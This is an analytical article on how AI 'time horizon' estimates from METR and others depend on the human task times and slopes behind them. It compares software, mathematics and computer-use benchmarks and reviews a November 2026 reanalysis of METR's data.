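The 50% horizons are similar because the method gives a model an even chance whenever b equals θ, which corresponds to the same human time on every benchmark. The remaining differences arise because Liu and colleagues averaged over groups of 15 tasks with similar predicted times. The table therefore doesn't show that AI is about equally advanced in software, machine learning and office work.

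The 80% horizons can differ because they depend on discrimination (a). For a model to have an 80% chance of success, a task's difficulty must be ln 4/a units below the model's ability. That gap is 0.35 units at the average discrimination of METR's tasks and 1.26 units at GDPval's. BRIDGE can therefore show that models are less consistent on GDPval, but the conversion into minutes still comes from software tasks.

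A single ability score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. BRIDGE had only SWE-bench results for Opus 4.5, which may explain why it ranks Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro while Epoch's index ranks them the other way round.

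Measurements with separate human times for each domain suggest that such differences affect horizons too. *AGI Progress Journal* reports that METR initially estimated horizons of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. In the Lyptus study of offensive security, both models had horizons of about three hours. The measurements are noisy and the two studies ran the models differently, but converting a single ability score into a horizon would have given each model the same horizon for both kinds of work.

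Giving each model a separate ability score in each domain would show which models are relatively strong at security or office work, but it wouldn't determine d. That requires timing people on some of the tasks, though perhaps not many. If the typical error for one task is two doublings, as on METR's suite, timing 20 tasks would determine d to within about 0.45 doublings, or a factor of 1.4. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, models' results could then supply rough times for the other 480. The 20 tasks would have to include both short and long ones, since the number of doublings per unit of difficulty may also differ between domains.

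## How the assumptions bias comparisons between domains

METR's July 2025 comparison used separate human times for each benchmark, so unlike BRIDGE it can show that AI is better at one kind of work than at another. METR found that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, similar to the roughly 100 minutes on its software suite. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a computer.

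Horizons for reasoning and programming doubled every two to six months, with mock AIME near the fast end at about three. Computer-use horizons grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. That lag is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or one every 4.3 months over two years. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software grew the slowest, doubling every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

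The size of the 50-fold gap is doubtful because the human times for the two domains come from different kinds of people and different kinds of guesswork. A gap that large is not implausible in itself. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it cites an observation that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years.

### Estimates since 2025

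Later work has added domains without redoing the original comparison. The Lyptus study of offensive security found horizons of about three hours for two leading models of early 2026. This puts offensive security somewhat behind general software work, but much less far behind than computer use.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered far more occupations. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

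You could turn these scores into horizons, but the result would depend almost entirely on the slope. With METR's slope (β) of 0.6, the horizon would have risen from 2.4 hours to 4 hours, doubling every 20 months. With a slope of 0.2, it would have risen from 6 hours to 28 hours, doubling every seven months. Human time only weakly predicted success on these tasks, so neither conversion is trustworthy.

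Even the lower starting figure is more than twice the 59 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, and workers judged the results, whereas METR's tasks require an agent to produce something that passes an automatic test. The difference may therefore come more from the choice of tasks and the pass mark than from models being better at office work than at programming.

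Nobody seems to have updated the computer-use figure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still gives horizons in computer use as 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, citing METR's 2025 study. METR's page of current measurements also refers readers to that study for other domains. The figure describes the best agents of March 2025, and a lot could have changed since.

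### Errors in level and errors in growth

A mistake in human times can shift a horizon, change its growth rate, or both. Suppose that the estimated time t̂ for a task is related to its true time t by

log₂ t̂ = a + b log₂ t

If b is 1, every estimated task time is wrong by the same factor, 2^a. The estimated horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time is right. If b is 1.5, a task that is four times as long as another is estimated to be eight times as long. If the slope is fitted to these estimated times, two doublings of the true horizon appear as three.

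The single-score method adds another source of growth errors, because the growth rate it gives is inversely proportional to the assumed slope.

If the estimated human times for a benchmark are all too long or too short by the same factor, the error cancels when you compare two models on that benchmark, but not when you compare two domains. For example, if the human times for mathematics are three times too long and those for office software are three times too short, the ratio of the mathematics time horizon to the office software one will be nine times too high, however many models researchers test.

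Stretching the scale can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the true horizons in two domains both rise from 10 minutes to 80 minutes. The human times in one domain are correct, and those in the other are correct at 10 minutes but stretched by a b of 1.5. The second domain's horizon would then appear to reach 3 hours 46 minutes, almost three times the first's.

A level error matters more for forecasting when growth is slower. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by ten months at mock AIME's doubling time of three months, and by five and a half years at Tesla's 20 months.

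### Whose time counts

A time horizon compares AI with people, so a domain looks more advanced if the people in it are slow. For the domains in METR's comparison, those people are:

- professionals new to the task (METR's software suite)
- a student who scores about ten on AIME
- a programmer practising for job interviews (LiveCodeBench)
- an engineer who already knows the code (SWE-bench Verified)
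- computer science students who had never used the software (OSWorld)

METR tried to match these groups where it could, but it is hard to define equal skill for a contest mathematician and a student using an unfamiliar menu. Almost anyone can quickly learn to centre a document's title, but most people will never solve the last question on the AIME.

The choice of AIME student affects the estimated growth rate of the time horizon as well as its level. If the student were a top scorer, question 15 would count as 48 minutes instead of almost four hours, while question 1 would stay at about five minutes. The range of question times would shrink from 5.6 doublings to 3.3, so the time horizon's doubling time would rise from three months to about five.

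The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume that the engineer already knows the code, which makes horizons shorter and growth faster than they would be under the standard used for METR's suite. METR says that its own times probably overestimate how long an expert needs.

Large gaps can also appear within a single field. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports 33- and 41-fold gaps between AI companies' internal tasks and METR's extrapolated trend, both of which concern AI research and software. These gaps are about as large as the one between programming and computer use.

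### Counting people's failures

METR applied the success correction to OSWorld, MATH and AIME but not to its software suite, and acknowledges that this may make the suite's horizons too short compared with those in other domains.

The size of the mismatch varies a lot. On OSWorld, the correction lengthens every task by 38%. On MATH, where Kwa answered 24 of 28 questions correctly, it adds about 17% on average. On AIME, the correction depends on the question. Under METR's assumptions, question 13 gets 19 minutes of the exam, and a student solves it about 21% of the time, so its corrected time is 90 minutes. A model that solves questions of this difficulty half the time would have a horizon of roughly 90 minutes with the correction and 19 minutes without it.

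Models' time horizons on Mock AIME and METR's software suite look similar partly because METR treated human failures differently in the two benchmarks. Without the correction for those failures, the best models would appear several times better at software than at contest mathematics.

Another way of accounting for human failure can change the estimated growth rate even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

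Much of the difference follows from the geometry of the two curves. Let the model have horizon h_m and slope β_m, and the participants horizon h_p and slope β_p. The two success rates are equal at the length x where

β_m(log₂ h_m − log₂ x) = β_p(log₂ h_p − log₂ x)

Solving for log₂ x gives

log₂ x = (β_m log₂ h_m − β_p log₂ h_p)/(β_m − β_p)

Each doubling of the model's horizon therefore adds β_m/(β_m − β_p) doublings to x. With a model slope of 0.6 and the participants' slope of 0.38, that is 2.7 doublings, which would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to 2.5 months. If the models' slopes also flattened towards the participants' slope, x would grow even faster.

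This measure addresses a reasonable question, but it depends on the participants' failures being informative, and METR doubts that many are. It also shows that two researchers can agree on every human time and model result and still report growth rates that differ by more than a factor of three.

### Horizons beyond the longest task

METR warns that many of its horizon estimates lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark. The direction of the effect differs between domains because models score near the top of some benchmarks and near the bottom of others.

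Suppose that two benchmarks both consist of 30-minute tasks and have a true slope of 1.2, and that the best model scores 90% on one and 10% on the other. Its true horizons are 1 hour 47 minutes and about eight minutes, a 13-fold gap. If researchers assume a slope of 0.6, they get 6 hours 20 minutes and about two and a half minutes, a 160-fold gap. Assuming too flat a slope pushes every horizon further from the length of the tasks, which exaggerates the gap between strong and weak domains.

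Assuming too steep a slope does the reverse. METR had no way to check which error it was making on MATH, WebArena or RLBench.

### Missing models and convenient benchmarks

A trend line through the best models can be wrong if the list of models leaves out strong ones. LiveCodeBench's leaderboard starts with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. Starting from a weak model makes growth look too fast. For example, if the horizon appears to double four times in a year, but a better early model would have had twice the starting horizon, then it really doubled only three times, and the doubling time is four months instead of three.

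Missing data on recent models has the opposite effect. METR's data for SWE-bench Verified leave out OpenAI's o1 and o3, two of the strongest models of their time. If either would have raised the best score, the estimated horizon at that date is too short.

The Tesla trend has the largest gap of this kind because it leaves out Waymo. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though it is unclear how to interpret the claim. At the speed METR assumes, even 1,000 miles would take 25 hours to drive, which gives a 50% horizon of about 17 hours. The 20-month doubling time may fairly describe Tesla's product, but it is weak evidence of how fast self-driving cars in general have improved.

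Leaderboards also mix different ways of running models. Some entries on OSWorld's leaderboard combine a main model with a smaller one that finds things on the screen, and METR dates these systems by the main model's release. Some of the apparent growth on OSWorld could therefore come from better software around the model. By contrast, Epoch AI tested models on several of the other benchmarks under standard conditions.

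The choice of benchmarks probably biases the comparison towards fast growth. METR needed benchmarks with published scores for many leading models, and developers are more likely to report scores on tests where their models are improving. METR suggests that benchmarks may also cover domains in which researchers already expected progress soon. Witkin, commenting on Transformer, says that the leading companies are aggressively training their models for all of these benchmarks.

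Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a signal that it has succeeded, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In METR's November 2026 update, Newsroom America reports, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, where no computer can supply the right answer. METR's 2025 comparison included neither this kind of work nor the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

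Nobody knows how large this bias is. It probably affects individual horizon estimates less than the claim that no domain shows slow growth, because domains where models have made no progress are unlikely to have popular benchmarks.

The table lists the main biases for each benchmark, with METR's software suite as the standard. "Too long" means the published method gives a longer horizon than that standard would.

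| Benchmark | Main mismatch | Horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | Success correction | Up to about 5 times too long for a 90-minute horizon | Too fast: 3 months with the correction, about 7 without |
| MATH | One strong solver's times | Too short, by half if he is twice as fast as usual | Depends on the assumed slope |
| GPQA Diamond | Two experts' guesses, perhaps faulty answer keys | Unclear for the best models | Unclear |
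| LiveCodeBench | One person's remembered times, few early models | Uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 if hard problems take twice as long as assumed | That error makes it 1.4 times too slow, but missing models make it too fast |
| SWE-bench Verified | Engineer who knows the code | Too short, perhaps by 5 to 18 times for small repairs | Too fast, by up to a factor of 2 |
| OSWorld | Students new to the software, success correction | Too long, by 1.4 times from the correction alone | Depends on the assumed slope |
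| WebArena | Recordings for only some tasks | Uncertain by a factor of about 3 | Depends on the assumed slope |
| RLBench | Software made the demonstrations | Probably too short, size unknown | Unknown |
| Tesla | No data from Waymo | Much too short for driving in general | Unclear |

### Could errors explain the computer-use gap?

OSWorld has the best human timing data of the short-horizon benchmarks, so it allows a rough test of whether the gap is real. *Where's my ten minute AGI* puts the best OSWorld score in the first half of 2025 at a little over 40%. The test uses an assumed distribution of task times, based on those Xie and colleagues recorded: 30% of tasks last 30 seconds, 40% last 1 minute 44 seconds, and 30% last 6 minutes. METR's success correction raises these times to 41 seconds, 2 minutes 24 seconds, and 8 minutes 17 seconds.

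A score of 40% and a slope of 0.6 then give a horizon of 1.4 minutes. This is 72 times shorter than a 100-minute horizon on METR's software suite, within METR's range of 40 to 100 times.

Correcting the slope can't close this gap. A model that completes fewer than half of the tasks has a horizon below the middle of their lengths, which in this example is 2.4 minutes whatever the slope. So even an extremely steep curve would lengthen the horizon only 1.7-fold and leave a 42-fold gap. A slope of 0.4, which is closer to what GPT-4V's results suggest, would widen the gap to about 90-fold.

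The exact score matters about as much as the slope. With a score of 30%, the horizon would be 46 seconds and the gap would be 130-fold. With a score of 50%, the gap would be 42-fold.

The growth rate is much less secure. GPT-4V's results on the three groups of tasks in April 2024 imply an overall score of about 12%. If the best score rose from 12% to 40% in about a year, the result depends on the slope as follows:

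| Slope β | Horizon at 40% | Gap to 100 min | Doublings from 12% to 40% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 min | 89 times | 4.2 | 2.9 months |
| 0.6 | 1.4 min | 72 times | 3.0 | 4.1 months |
| 1.2 | 1.6 min | 61 times | 1.9 | 6.4 months |

Tripling the slope changes the gap by less than a third but makes the doubling time more than twice as long. METR's finding that computer use was far behind therefore depends much less on the slope than its finding that computer use was improving at a similar rate.

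#### Errors in the human times

If the slope can't explain the gap, errors in the human times would have to explain it. To close the gap, OSWorld's tasks would have to take 72 times as long as recorded. The median task, which students finished in 112 seconds, would then take more than two hours, and times measured with a clock can't be that far off.

OSWorld's times are probably too long, since an experienced user would be faster than the students, and this makes the gap look too small. Removing the success correction, to match METR's suite, would widen the gap to about 100-fold.

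Faulty tasks could bias the comparison the other way. If the 28% of attempts that students failed were all on tasks that nobody can complete, a score of 40% would mean that the best agents completed 55% of the possible tasks. METR's correction would also be unnecessary. The horizon would then be 2.3 minutes and the gap 43-fold. Some OSWorld tasks may well be faulty, but these figures assume that no student made a mistake.

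The software times could also be too long, because they come from people new to the projects. On issues in METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing the suite's 100 minutes by that ratio would give 5.6 to 20 minutes and reduce the gap to between four- and 14-fold. But this isn't a fair comparison, because OSWorld's students were newcomers too. Knowing the project in advance should also save much less time on the suite's tasks than on issues in METR's own code, because METR designed the suite's tasks to be self-contained.

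On this evidence, most of the gap was real in early 2025. The median OSWorld task took students under two minutes, and the best agents failed more than half of the benchmark's tasks.

#### What the gap means

A real gap in horizons could come from inaccurate mouse clicks rather than from agents losing track of long computer tasks. In Xie and colleagues' sample of 550 failures, which METR cites, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks, and the agents had often planned the right steps.

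Suppose better clicking had turned three quarters of the failures in early 2025 into successes. The score would rise from 40% to 85%, and the horizon would rise to 23 minutes if the slope is 0.6, or 11 minutes if it is 1.2. The gap would shrink from 72-fold to between four- and nine-fold. This is an upper estimate of the effect, because the sample comes from weaker 2024 agents and many failures probably had more than one cause.

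Difficulty with clicking is a less convincing explanation for WebArena, where agents can read the page as text. METR raises this objection and doesn't settle on a cause. If one missing skill accounts for much of the gap, computer-use horizons could jump when developers fix the problem, instead of rising with software horizons and keeping a steady gap.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty over much of this gap. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's suite, two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. That range contains 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings between a two-minute horizon and a 100-minute one. If computer tasks behaved the same way, agents would need far less improvement to catch up than a 50-fold gap suggests. Nobody has published enough task-level results to tell whether they do.

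### The November 2026 reanalysis

A reanalysis of METR's software data from 29 November 2026 gives the most direct evidence so far on how errors in human time estimates affect horizons. In it, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and doubling times after allowing for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks where nobody succeeded and METR used a rough estimate.

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

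- Including uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The factor of 2.3 fits METR's estimate that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4-fold. An error that large would require METR's participants to be, on average, as unusual as one fairly fast or slow person. That seems unlikely for a large random sample, but METR recruited many of them through its employees' networks.

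Other work suggests the same. Barry, who has studied METR's modelling choices, recalls hearing that only about 60% of the estimates for some of METR's tasks fell within a factor of three of the measured times. In response, Korenblit raised the typical estimation error assumed in his model of METR's data from a factor of 2.2 to 3.5, and the results changed little.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to check. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true growth rate is higher than estimated.

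The results can also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, most horizon estimates stayed within their earlier confidence intervals, but METR reports that the growth trend was slightly different.

#### Why other benchmarks may be less robust

METR's growth rate is stable in large part because its suite covers an enormous range of task lengths. If the people who attempt a benchmark's longest tasks are twice as fast as those who attempt its shortest, with a steady change in between, the recorded range is one doubling too narrow. METR's suite spans about 16 doublings, so the true growth rate would be about 6% higher than the measured one. LiveCodeBench spans only 4.3 doublings by METR's estimate, so its true growth rate would be 23% higher.

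The effect of counting failures also depends on the benchmark. The horizon on METR's suite doubled 14.4 times, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if counting failures lengthened the earliest horizon by 28% and the latest by 47%, it would add only 0.2 doublings. On AIME, the success correction multiplies the shortest question time by 1.02 and the longest by ten, which adds 3.3 doublings to a range of 2.3 doublings.

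Duration proxies can also be wrong in ways that depend on task length. Annotators who know the code underestimate small repairs most, and polished recordings may leave out the same few minutes of planning from every task. Random errors largely average out over hundreds of tasks, but errors that depend on task length would remain in a benchmark of any size. On SWE-bench Verified, 455 of the 500 problems are estimated to take less than an hour, so an error that is larger for short tasks affects most of the useful range.

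ErnestScribbler could also measure how much people differ, because METR had timed several people on many of its tasks. The LiveCodeBench times come from one programmer's memory, and the AIME times rest on one former contestant's assumptions. Resampling can't show how far either person's estimates are from a typical person's times.

METR fitted its slopes for the software suite to task-level results, so the reanalysis could recalculate the curve when the human times changed. For OSWorld and WebArena, METR assumed the slope. If the assumed slope is wrong, the doubling time is wrong by the same factor, and reanalyzing human times on the software suite cannot detect the error.

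The factor of 2.3 is probably a minimum for benchmarks with cruder time estimates. If the time horizons for two domains were each off by that factor in opposite directions, the ratio between them would be off by a factor of 5.3. That would be enough to reverse the order of mathematics and programming in METR's comparison, but computer use would still be about 14 times behind.
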